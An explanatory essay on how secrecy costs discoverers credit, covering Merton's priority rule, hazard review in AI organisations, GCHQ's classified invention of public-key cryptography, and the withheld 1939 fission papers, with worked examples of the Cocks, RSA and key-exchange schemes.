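# Lost credit for classified and withheld discoveries, from GCHQ's public-key cryptography to AI research

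## How discoveries earn credit and what secrecy removes

A scientist normally earns credit for a discovery by being the first to make it public. Publication attaches a name and a date to the result. Other researchers then test, use and cite it, and their acknowledgement later helps the finder win a prize, a professorship or a grant. Some discoveries skip this process or enter it decades late because governments classify them, companies keep them from competitors, or, occasionally, the finders decide they are too dangerous to release. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in secret years before American academics published the idea, and for a long time the academics had all the credit. A *withheld finding* is a result that its finders or their institution deliberately keep from the public, wholly or in part.

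### The priority rule

The standard account of why being first matters comes from Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University. In a 1957 paper on disputes over priority, he proposed that science rewards discoveries with public recognition from qualified peers. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he argued that a scientist comes to own a discovery by giving it away. Until the result is published for anyone to read and use, colleagues have little reason to treat it as that scientist's contribution. After publication, the scientist cannot charge for it or keep anyone from building on it, and owns only the acknowledged fact of having found it. Under the priority rule, recognition goes to whoever first makes the result public. Scientists therefore compete to be first, although the runner-up sometimes gets some credit, and researchers have since measured the difference.

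Some forms of recognition carry more prestige than others. Merton ranked eras named after a person, such as Newtonian or Darwinian, at the top, and the Nobel Prize somewhat lower. Below these come laws and constants that carry a finder's name (Planck's constant, the Gini coefficient), then medals, named chairs and election to learned societies. The smallest form of recognition is the citation, which Merton thought the most basic of all. A citation tells readers where to look and credits the author of the earlier work, but researchers cannot give that credit for work they have never seen.

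Many investigators in the seventeenth century kept their results to themselves. Merton, drawing on work with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, credited Henry Oldenburg, who edited the Royal Society's new *Transactions*, with persuading them to accept a trade in which scientists disclosed their results openly and the institution guaranteed them the honour.

Merton argued that income, promotion and access to equipment all derive from recognition. He also described how advantage compounds. Researchers whose early work impresses their peers get better posts, with better equipment and better colleagues, which improves their chances of impressing their peers again. If he was right, a young researcher whose finding is withheld loses both the publication and the opportunities it would have led to. An eminent researcher should lose rather less.

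### Multiple discovery

Researchers hurry to publish because someone else may get there first. People working independently often find the same thing, which is called *multiple discovery*. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, put the number of recorded cases in the thousands. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. Some were nearly simultaneous, while in others the second finder came years later and knew nothing of the first. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left unpublished results that other people had to discover again.

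The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Merton held an extreme version of this view, writing in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including the ones that look unique (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). This is hard to test, partly because, as Merton noted, the records show who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed. Nobody therefore knows how many competent researchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If one agency employs nearly everyone with the right training and equipment, the second discovery could take a long time.

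Withheld findings are more direct evidence on this than most of the cases on the old lists. When two scientists publish in the same year, it is often unclear whether one had heard about the other's work. If the earlier finding was a well-kept secret, most of that doubt goes away. The time between a withheld finding and its first independent public discovery, called its *rediscovery time*, then gives some idea of how far ahead the secret work was. During that time, the secret discoverers can still hope for permission to publish first.

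Dates matter because someone else will probably make the same discovery. Merton wrote that scientists in open research who know this hide their early work so that nobody forestalls them, rush out premature papers to stake a claim, and quarrel over who was first. In one survey he cited, eminent American scientists ranked rivalry second only to curiosity as a motive for their work. A researcher under a secrecy order or a company's publication ban may feel the same pressure but can do little except wait.

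### Priority, recognition and career credit

People use "credit" for three things that usually come together but that secrecy separates. *Priority* is the status of having found something first. *Recognition* is acknowledgement by peers, through citation, naming, prizes or reputation. *Career credit* is evidence of achievement that an employer, a funder or a promotion committee will act on. *The reward system of science* (2017), which starts from Merton's work, defines recognition broadly enough to include material as well as symbolic rewards. That is reasonable for open science, where material rewards tend to follow symbolic ones, but it obscures the cases in secret work where a researcher receives one without the other.

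Suppose that in March 2025 Mara, a researcher at an AI company, finds an inexpensive way to remove a language model's safety training. She records it in a dated internal memo, two colleagues reproduce the result, and the company decides to keep it secret. In May 2026 a university group finds the same method and publishes it. Other researchers cite the group and name the method after it. Mara still has priority, and anyone allowed to read the memo can verify it. She has no recognition, because the people who would cite her do not know that the memo exists. When she applies for a university post, her confidentiality agreement stops her from describing the work, and the hiring committee sees fourteen months without a paper. She may have career credit inside the company, but she has none outside it.

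What Mara loses depends on what the company does. If it promotes her on the strength of the memo, she has career credit there but still no recognition. Merton's claim that advancement derives from the recognition of peers does not hold in this case, because her manager can read the memo and her peers cannot. If the company deletes the memo, she may in practice lose priority as well, since she can no longer show that she was first. If it opens its files in 2060, historians can restore her priority and some recognition, but by then she will probably have no use for career credit.

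Even Mara's priority is weaker than it looks because, in Merton's account, scientists securely own a discovery only once they publish it. The university group can fairly reply that it was the one that made the method public.

### Who decides to withhold a finding

Institutions withhold findings to protect state security, to gain a commercial advantage, or because a finding could harm the public. These reasons can overlap, but they are worth distinguishing because different people make the decision depending on the reason, and a researcher who wants it reversed has to know whom to persuade.

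In the United States, only government officials with the training and legal authority to do so can release classified information, as Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and other groups, explains in its guidance on publication norms. These officials may release all of a document, part of it or none. Neither the discoverer nor the director of the discoverer's laboratory has a say. Some information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", which means it is classified by default and officials can make it public only after a formal evaluation.

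A company can keep a finding secret to protect its advantage over competitors, without an official's approval and even if the finding isn't dangerous. Employees have usually agreed to this in advance, by contract, and the company pays them for it. It can also reward a secret invention with a bonus or a promotion, but this gives the inventor career credit only within the company.

When a discovery is withheld because it could endanger the public, there is no settled authority over the decision. The finder may decide alone not to publish, or an employer or journal may decide. Partnership on AI notes that in 2012 *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how avian flu can spread between mammals, and that in 2018 a journal published a synthesis of horsepox even though microbiologists feared it would help someone bring back smallpox.

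It can also be unclear when such a secret should end. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw normally warns the software's maker first and can publish once it is fixed, often within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that misuse of AI is often harder to fix because it exploits social habits. They give the example of criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A software patch cannot remove the habit of trusting a familiar voice. A researcher who discovers a hazard with no fix may therefore wait indefinitely for credit, rather than the few weeks a security researcher may wait.

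How much credit discoverers lose also depends on what their institution withholds. They can lose all recognition if it withholds the idea itself, but need not lose much if it publishes the result and withholds only a component. When the AI company OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it did not at first release the trained weights of the larger versions, the numbers a user needs to run the model, citing the risk that people would mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated a version of the model, partly to show that the precaution was futile. It was still publicly known that OpenAI had built GPT-2.

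A company can also cite hazard as its reason for secrecy when its real reason is competition. Partnership on AI lists this among the ways in which publication norms could go wrong. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines an information hazard as material that could meaningfully increase someone's capacity for misuse, and commercial confidentiality as the protection of trade secrets and competitive position. Even with these definitions, outsiders often cannot tell which one applies, because the evidence is in the document that the company will not show them.

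### Hazard review in AI organisations

*Hazard review* is an institution's check, before publication, of whether a result could help someone do serious harm. According to Partnership on AI, this review in AI organisations can range from a checklist for the individual researcher to an approval process with several stages and groups of reviewers. It resembles the work of university review boards, except that those boards protect the people who take part in experiments and generally review research before it begins.

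Conjecture, an AI company, has published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, under which staff mark each internal project secret, private or public. They may share a secret project only with selected individuals and a private one only with selected groups. When in doubt, they ask the project leader or an appointed coordinator. The company worries about ideas that would bring forward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. It expects AI safety research to produce such ideas, so a researcher there who sets out to do safety work can end up with a result that must be kept secret. Ideas that make AI more capable are also worth money, so a hazardous finding may also be a valuable trade secret.

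Shevlane and Dafoe want reviewers to ask whether potential attackers could find the result for themselves, whether they could understand and apply it, and whether publication would do more for the people working on defences. Reviewers will also hear the argument from multiple discovery, that a result may as well be released because another group is about to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because a field in which everyone reasoned this way would hold nothing back. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like to see across the whole field. Their framework covers only security and does not consider the researcher's own credit. Career credit is also missing from their list of publication's other benefits, which includes economic growth and the advancement of science.

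Navaie proposes a stricter form of review. A committee would include the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject, though a company could in some cases use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert. To restrict a result, the committee would have to put five things in writing:

- who could misuse it, how and on what scale
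- how plausible and how severe the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- what level of disclosure the committee has chosen
- when, or under what condition, it will look at the decision again

The committee's members would then sign an entry in a public log, and anyone could contest the restriction before a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. This would make it harder to hide a commercial motive, but would do less for the discoverer. The log entry would list the categories of material withheld and the committee's members, so the head of the project would appear on a public record, but a junior colleague who had the idea would not.

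Reviewers have their own reasons to be cautious. Partnership on AI points out that an organisation may hold back safe research because not publishing feels like the careful choice. That caution hurts the researcher. One situation Partnership on AI wants to prevent is that of a researcher who fears misuse, keeps quiet, and loses professional credit because there was no way to register the insight without publishing it in full. In a white paper, it urges research leaders to commend those who identify harmful consequences of their work. Such praise is worth having, but a hiring committee elsewhere will probably never hear of it.

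### Two questions about missing credit

The prospect of losing credit may push people to publish work they would otherwise hold back. Merton's account suggests that it should, since scientists publish to earn recognition, the only reward that belongs to them. Partnership on AI imagines a talented beginner who chooses an organisation with no hazard review because publishing everything is good for a career. The example is plausible but hypothetical, and people who publish hazardous work may have other reasons. They may believe in openness as a principle, think the work helps defenders, or expect a rival to publish next month. Showing that credit drove the decision requires cases in which researchers had a real choice and left some evidence of their motives.

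The other question is whether researchers can get credit without disclosure. Oldenburg offered honour in exchange for open results. Credit without disclosure would mean granting honour, or at least career credit, for a result that most of the people granting it cannot read. Priority looks easier to establish than recognition, because a researcher can in principle prove a document's date without showing its contents. Peers normally grant recognition after they have tested a result and built on it, and they cannot do either with a secret memo.

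## GCHQ's secret invention of public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret information that controls how a cipher scrambles a text. Someone had to carry the key between them by a safe route, which was slow and expensive for an army. In a network of 1,000 stations, couriers would have to deliver 499,500 keys for every pair to have its own, and start again whenever the keys changed. In the late 1960s, British military planners expected small, cheap radios to put every soldier in constant contact with an officer, but they could not see how to supply the keys. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), they asked James Ellis to look into the problem at the beginning of 1969.

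Ellis worked for the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. He was a physicist by training and had come from the Post Office research station where Tommy Flowers built Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer. Colleagues brought him problems they thought impossible, but GCHQ never put him in charge of an important research group.

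### Ellis's existence proof

Cryptographers assumed that sender and recipient had to share a secret, since otherwise the recipient would know no more than an eavesdropper. Ellis changed his mind after reading an October 1944 Bell Telephone Laboratories report, which proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add loud noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, while the recipient, who knew exactly what had been added, could subtract it and hear the speech. The speaker needed no key. Ellis concluded that this worked because the recipient took part in the encipherment.

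In January 1970, Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* extended the idea to digital messages. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987) that the question had come to him in bed one night and that the proof took a few minutes. A cipher machine with no random element always turns the same input into the same output, so a look-up table can describe it completely. Ellis imagined three such tables and assumed that the eavesdropper had copies of all three.

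1. The recipient picks a random key, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the number found there.
2. The sender looks up that number together with the message in the second table, and sends back the entry.
3. The recipient looks up this entry together with the original key in the third table, whose compiler has arranged it so that the message appears there.

Suppose the first table turns key 1 into 2. The recipient picks 1 as the key and sends 2. To send message 3, the sender looks it up in column 2 of the second table, finds 1, and sends that. Column 1 of the third table reverses column 2 of the second, so the recipient, who knows the key is 1, looks up the 1 received in that column and finds 3. An eavesdropper sees the 2 and the 1 but does not know which column of the third table to use. Tables this small would be easy to search, but with keys and messages of 100 bits, about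 20 letters of text, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ entries to search, which is more than 10³⁰. The number the recipient sends is now called the public key, and the number the recipient keeps is called the private key.

Ellis acknowledged that nobody could build these tables. He also objected that his own argument allowed the users a table of 2²⁰⁰ entries while ruling out a far smaller search by the eavesdropper. He answered that he had shown only that no theorem forbade such a system. A practical version would need a process that anyone could carry out but only someone with special information could reverse. His own attempts to find one had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times". GCHQ's experts accepted his reasoning and then, according to Singh, spent three years looking for a suitable function without finding one.

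### Cocks's scheme

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea as a curiosity. Cocks worked out a solution that evening, and remembered it taking half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said he thought being new had helped, because he had not realised how many people had already tried.

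Cocks set out the method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* on 20 November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, checks that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1, and sends their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover the message, but an eavesdropper who knows only N would have to factorise it.

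With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35. Suppose the message is 3.

- **Encryption:** the sender computes 3³⁵ mod 35 = 12 and sends 12.
- **Preparation:** the recipient needs a number P′ for which 5 × P′ leaves remainder 1 on division by 6, which is Q − 1. That number is 5, since 25 = 4 × 6 + 1. The recipient also needs a Q′ for which 7 × Q′ leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, which is P − 1. That number is 3, since 21 = 5 × 4 + 1.
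- **Decryption:** the recipient computes 12⁵ mod 7 = 3 and 12³ mod 5 = 3. The only number below 35 that leaves remainder 3 on division by both 7 and 5 is 3, the original message.

This works because of a theorem by the seventeenth-century French mathematician Pierre de Fermat. If p is prime, raising a number to a power that is one more than a multiple of p − 1 gives back the same number modulo p. The sender has already raised 3 to the power 35. Raising the result to the power 5 makes the total power 35 × 5 = 175, which is 29 × 6 + 1, so this gives 3 modulo 7. Raising it to the power 3 instead makes the total 35 × 3 = 105, which is 26 × 4 + 1, so this gives 3 modulo 5.

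A number as small as 35 is easy to factorise, but Cocks estimated that the work of factorising N grew roughly with its fourth root, while the work of encrypting and decrypting grew only with a small power of its number of digits. Larger primes would therefore require a little more work from the users and vastly more from an eavesdropper.

The published version of this method is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In RSA the sender raises the message to a power called the public exponent, e, which need not be N. The recipient can choose any e that shares no factor with (P − 1)(Q − 1), then finds a private exponent, d, such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). With the primes 5 and 7, (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 24. If e is 5, the sender encrypts the message 3 by computing 3⁵ mod 35 = 33. In this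 case d is also 5, since 5 × 5 = 24 + 1, and the recipient recovers the message by computing 33⁵ mod 35 = 3. With primes of realistic size, d is normally enormous, and nobody knows how to find it from e without factorising N.

Cocks's scheme is the case of RSA in which the encryption exponent e equals the modulus N. RSA also allows a small e, which makes encryption much quicker. Cocks's scheme decrypts separately modulo each prime, which takes less computation than a single calculation modulo N, and RSA's users later began doing the same. Ellis considered the differences between the two schemes superficial.

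### Williamson's key exchange

Soon afterwards Cocks explained the scheme to Malcolm Williamson, a school friend who had also just joined GCHQ. The two had represented Britain at the 1968 Mathematical Olympiad. Williamson did not believe the scheme could work. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake, but came up with a second method instead.

Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described a scheme in which the message crosses the line three times. The sender raises it to a secret power, the recipient raises the result to another secret power, and then the sender and recipient each undo their own step in turn. The order of the steps does not affect the result, so the recipient recovers the original message even though it was encrypted every time it was sent. The scheme was slow because the parties sent three bits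 for every bit of message, compared with two in Cocks's scheme.

Two and a half years later, Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, presented a simpler method that gives two people a shared key instead of sending a message. Both know a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11, which an eavesdropper may also know. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 9 and sends 2⁹ mod 11 = 6. The first computes 6³ mod 11 and the second computes 8⁹ mod 11. Both get 7, which was never sent, and can use it as the key for an ordinary cipher. With large enough numbers, nobody has published a quick way to work out the secret powers from the numbers sent. Outside GCHQ, the method is known as Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

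The exact date when Williamson discovered the key exchange is unclear. Singh places the discovery in that first evening's work in early 1974, but Williamson's paper of 21 January 1974 contains only the three-pass scheme, and the earliest internal paper on the key exchange that GCHQ has published is from 10 August 1976. Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of it long before writing it up. Ellis had also described it so often inside GCHQ that colleagues credited him with it, and in his 1987 history he said that the credit was Williamson's.

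### The public discovery

Whitfield Diffie spent the early 1970s travelling around the United States with his wife, Mary, and discussing cryptography with anyone who would talk. This account comes from two *New York Times* articles by Peter Wayner, reproduced in UC Irvine's *ICS 54* (2000). In September 1974 Diffie had a half-hour appointment with Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, and they talked until nearly midnight. Many of Hellman's colleagues assumed that cryptography was classified from birth, like atomic secrets. A Berkeley student then told Diffie that Ralph Merkle was trying to find a way for strangers to communicate securely. Diffie persuaded the student that this was impossible, then went back to thinking about it. Merkle later joined Hellman as a graduate student.

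Diffie and Hellman presented the idea of public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976 but had no practical method for it. They published the key exchange that November in *New Directions in Cryptography*. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman issued their scheme as an MIT memorandum on 4 April 1977 and in a journal in February 1978.

| Idea | GCHQ's internal paper | First public version | Rediscovery time |
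|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption in principle | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6 years 5 months |
| A workable scheme based on factorising | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | about 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 3 months |

If Williamson did find the key exchange in early 1974, the last figure rises to nearly three years. The lead for the other two ideas is more certain, and it is short considering how few people were working on the subject in public. Hellman told Wayner that he, Diffie and Merkle had been "working in a vacuum", without the classified literature. Ellis did get his decisive hint from a report that the American government had classified, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). But Cocks needed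 only Ellis's question and some university number theory, and outsiders knew the number theory too.

The academics Merkle and Hellman also built a public-key system based on the knapsack problem. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the closed community, including GCHQ, had anticipated it. Shamir later broke the system.

### Why GCHQ neither used nor published it

Ellis had been trying to save money on key distribution, but in the 1970s his solution would have cost too much. Cocks told Chalkdust that it would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. GCHQ seriously considered it but decided not to go ahead, which Cocks thought was the right decision. Williamson roughly estimated in 1976 that an ordinary minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key.

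Williamson had also begun to doubt the whole theory. He could not prove that his method was secure, although he admitted that nobody could prove this of ordinary ciphers either. He wrote that choosing suitable numbers would take someone who knew more number theory, and that he lacked the background to follow new research on computational complexity. Because of secrecy, he could ask only people with clearance for help. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, pointed out that an academic in his position could have asked the best people anywhere in the world. Apart from the lost credit, secrecy harmed GCHQ by making a correct result look less reliable than it was.

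Ellis wrote that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptographers reveal their secrets only for the historical record, once secrecy has no further use, because cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. GCHQ may also have wanted to protect its intelligence sharing. It had passed Cocks's idea to its allies, and LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* attributes the secrecy to a wish to hide how closely GCHQ worked with America's National Security Agency (NSA). That claim comes from a brief second-hand summary of an interview, and the other accounts do not give this reason.

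GCHQ's managers also ruled out a patent, partly because it would have meant disclosing the method. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public and block them, but his managers refused. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had not yet published, so GCHQ could still have been first to publish Cocks's scheme.

Schneier, an American cryptographer, thought GCHQ had found the mathematics without understanding its significance. He argued that the British did not see their invention as an answer to the key management problem because armies distribute keys down the chain of command and soldiers don't need to write securely to strangers. GCHQ's internal papers contradict that claim about key management. In his 1970 report, Ellis called the remote setting of keys a "very profitable use", and Williamson meant his shared number to serve as a key.

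Schneier's claim that digital signatures never occurred to the British is better supported. Nothing in the papers by Ellis, Cocks and Williamson suggests otherwise. To sign a message, the owner of a private key uses it to compute a number from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the number came from that owner. Cocks's scheme could have done this because it is a special case of RSA, which can be used for signing. People inside a hierarchy that already vouches for its members need signatures less than people doing business with strangers. Cocks told Chalkdust that he had not foreseen where the technology would go, because hardly anyone except governments used cryptography then.

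### The disclosure of 1997

Diffie heard rumours in the early 1980s, and in September 1982 he went to Cheltenham to meet Ellis. The two men's accounts of the evening differ. Singh, who seems to have heard the story from the Diffies, reports that Diffie asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography. After a long pause, Ellis said he did not know how much he should say, but that "you people did much more with it than we did".

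Ellis gave his version in a classified memo, which Bomgardner summarised for the NSA's history centre in *Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis had put off several requests to meet and had consulted both agencies, and the NSA had warned him that Diffie was looking for snippets of information. The two men drank three pints of strong cider each, and Ellis had to walk Diffie around the town to sober him up. When Diffie asked how he had invented the method, Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Bomgardner's summary does not include the concession that the academics had done more with the idea. Ellis may well have made it, and he had good reason to leave it out of a memo to his employers. But people often quote it as the inventor's verdict on who deserves the credit, when the report that he said it comes from one of the rival claimants.

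GCHQ nearly announced the work in 1984. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, told Singh that management wanted to win over customers outside the military. The plan collapsed in the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, after he retired, and CESG decided to keep it internal. CESG explained what had changed in its eventual introduction to the history, which the mailing-list post *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Peter, 1997) quotes in full. Since 1994 CESG had been responsible for the communications security of the whole government, and it wanted to be more open. Then Cocks solved a problem from a recent RSA conference and was due to present the solution in Cirencester. Someone might ask him whether he had invented RSA, and the rules would have obliged him to deny it.

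CESG put Ellis's history online on 16 December 1997, and Cocks began his talk two days later with a short account of the secret work. Ellis had died on 25 November, aged 73. His family had known that he worked at GCHQ, but not what he had discovered there.

### Early doubts about the documents

GCHQ based its claim to one of the most valuable inventions of the century on web pages that it had typed up itself. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In a longer version of the article, Campbell added that the papers did not indicate where they had first appeared or who had received them, and that CESG would not supply copies of the originals. Outsiders could not rule out that someone had altered the wording or the dates. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson also questioned the claim.

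The claim had some support from the start. Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, remarked on the day of the release that he had heard intelligence people use the phrase "non-secret encryption". Diffie had known of Ellis's work for years and accepted the claim. Stronger evidence came later from the NSA. Bomgardner describes an internal memorandum of 15 October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's publications and referred to a top secret 1974 paper by Williamson and a classified July 1976 paper by Ellis. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) quotes the document archive Cryptome on a secret 1986 NSA review that cites Ellis, Williamson and Cocks. The National Security Archive in Washington has a scan of Ellis's 1970 report with its SECRET stamps, the kind of document Field had asked for.

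The evidence is weakest for Cocks. A review from 1986 cannot show that he was ahead of a scheme published in 1977. The date of his work depends on GCHQ's own copy of his note and on Williamson's paper of January 1974, which cites the note and compares the efficiency of the two men's methods. Arenth's memorandum confirms that Williamson wrote a paper on the subject in 1974. This evidence is indirect, but a forger would have had to alter several documents consistently, and no serious alternative account has emerged. Publishing a code in 1973 that could later be matched only to the exact text of Cocks's note would have settled the date without revealing the note's contents.

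### What the inventors received, and what they said

Between 1976 and 1997 the academics received all the public recognition. Diffie put his patent royalties at about $10,000, but told Wayner that the invention had brought him 20 years of good jobs, worth more than a million dollars. One person at RSA Data Security, which sold the MIT scheme, estimated that MIT had made about $10 million from it. The company was sold for $200 million in 1996. When Singh searched the web in the late 1990s, he found 1,382 pages that mentioned Diffie and 15 that mentioned Cocks.

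Strangers inside GCHQ congratulated Cocks, and he eventually became the agency's chief mathematician, although it is unclear how much the 1973 note helped his career. Williamson moved to California. Ellis lost the most of the three because he received neither public recognition nor an important group to run.

Public honours for the British came late. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers named their work a Milestone in 2010, the Royal Society elected Cocks a fellow in 2015, and the NSA admitted all three to its Hall of Honor in 2021, a year after Diffie. The 2015 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, went to Diffie and Hellman alone. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported that in March 2016 the agency released two of Ellis's papers alongside a speech at MIT in which its director asked technology companies to help deal with criminals' use of encryption.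 The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, suspected that GCHQ released the papers to remind people of its credentials.

Cocks told Singh, "You don't get involved in this business for public recognition." He learned of RSA one lunchtime from *Scientific American*. He later said it was awkward when academics he worked with asked him about the rumours, and he spoke of the 1997 announcement as a way of clearing the air. He had found some reassurance in "being in the shadows". He told Chalkdust that academics who move into intelligence work have to learn to give up the glory.

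Williamson sounds less content. He told Singh that he had accepted the situation and got on with his life, but he told Wayner that he felt bad when others discovered the solution. He put this down to the restrictions of working for a government. His one regret, according to Singh, was that GCHQ had not patented the work. Both men spoke after the disclosure, when they had some of the recognition they said they could do without. Ellis left no public statement about his own credit. When Diffie suggested in 1982 that he and Cocks must be annoyed, Ellis replied that he could not discuss such matters.

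### Who deserves the credit

The simplest position is that whoever finds something first deserves the credit. The NSA's Hall of Honor page, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, describes the three as having "scooped" their outside counterparts. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) places them alongside the six researchers in the United States as founders of internet security. On this view, the long secrecy explains why nobody credited them at the time but does not lessen their achievement.

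Schneier and Campbell think credit belongs to whoever makes a result usable. GCHQ built nothing with its invention in the 1970s, and even people working in defence had to wait for the academics' work. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first heard of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986 the RSA algorithm was running in monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. All of this would probably have happened without Ellis's idea. Schneier therefore called the British work "an interesting footnote" and saw no reason to rename RSA after Cocks.

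The history supports them on influence, but usability is a poor test of who should have the credit. Diffie and Hellman had no practical method in June 1976 either, so under a strict version of the test, credit for the founding idea would go to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at MIT, which Schneier does not want. Diffie and Hellman made the question public, so anyone could work on it, and the MIT group had an answer within a year. Ellis's question took three years to answer, and was answered only because Patterson happened to mention it to a new recruit who knew number theory. This argument for the academics is better than the one from usability, and is close to Merton's view that scientists come to own a discovery by giving it away.

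The argument also works better against GCHQ than against its employees, who were not free to give their work away. Hellman replied that they had agreed to work in secret, with large budgets and classified knowledge behind them. This is partly fair, since they had accepted the general terms of the job. But Cocks had been there for about two months when he wrote his note, and he could hardly have known what he was giving up. Williamson did ask to publish, and his managers overruled him.

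Hellman was more generous about the discovery itself. He compared such ideas to gold nuggets that God had left in the forest, and wondered whether someone who stubs a toe on one deserves credit for finding it, though he also pointed out that he had shared his. Singh reports that he suggested each side should be a footnote in the other's history. This would still be unequal for Ellis, Cocks and Williamson, because their work was kept secret for more than twenty years.

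## The withheld fission papers of 1939 to 1946

GCHQ could show outsiders only its own copies of what its mathematicians had written. A generation earlier, American physicists who withheld their research on nuclear fission left their papers with a journal, which recorded when each one arrived. They withheld the work because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and at first no government had asked them to.

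At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct how a few physicists tried to keep the answer from Germany.

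### Szilard's scheme

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, which made colleagues suspect he was after money. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would never work, and were right about the versions he then had in mind.

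By January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job. When he raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and saw no reason to act as if one were coming.

On 2 February Szilard wrote an oddly timid letter to the Nobel laureate Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He said he was writing only to explain a cable that he might send some weeks later, if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

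Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

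When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought continued silence would force Joliot to withhold his results too, since the Americans could read Joliot's results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who administered the Columbia group.

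While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf drafted a cable to Halban, which Weisskopf sent on 31 March. It proposed an arrangement with three parts:

1. Physicists would send their papers to the journals as usual.
2. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow.
3. The authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

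The journal's record of when a paper arrived would protect its author's priority. Circulating the manuscripts would preserve some recognition, because the people best able to judge a result could still read it and build on it. But an author would have nothing to show a ministry or an employer outside that group, and the arrangement would do little good unless nearly everyone joined. When Eugene Wigner, a friend of Szilard's at Princeton, asked the Cambridge physicist Paul Dirac for support, he wrote that American scientists were willing to cooperate but that their interests might suffer if they did so alone.

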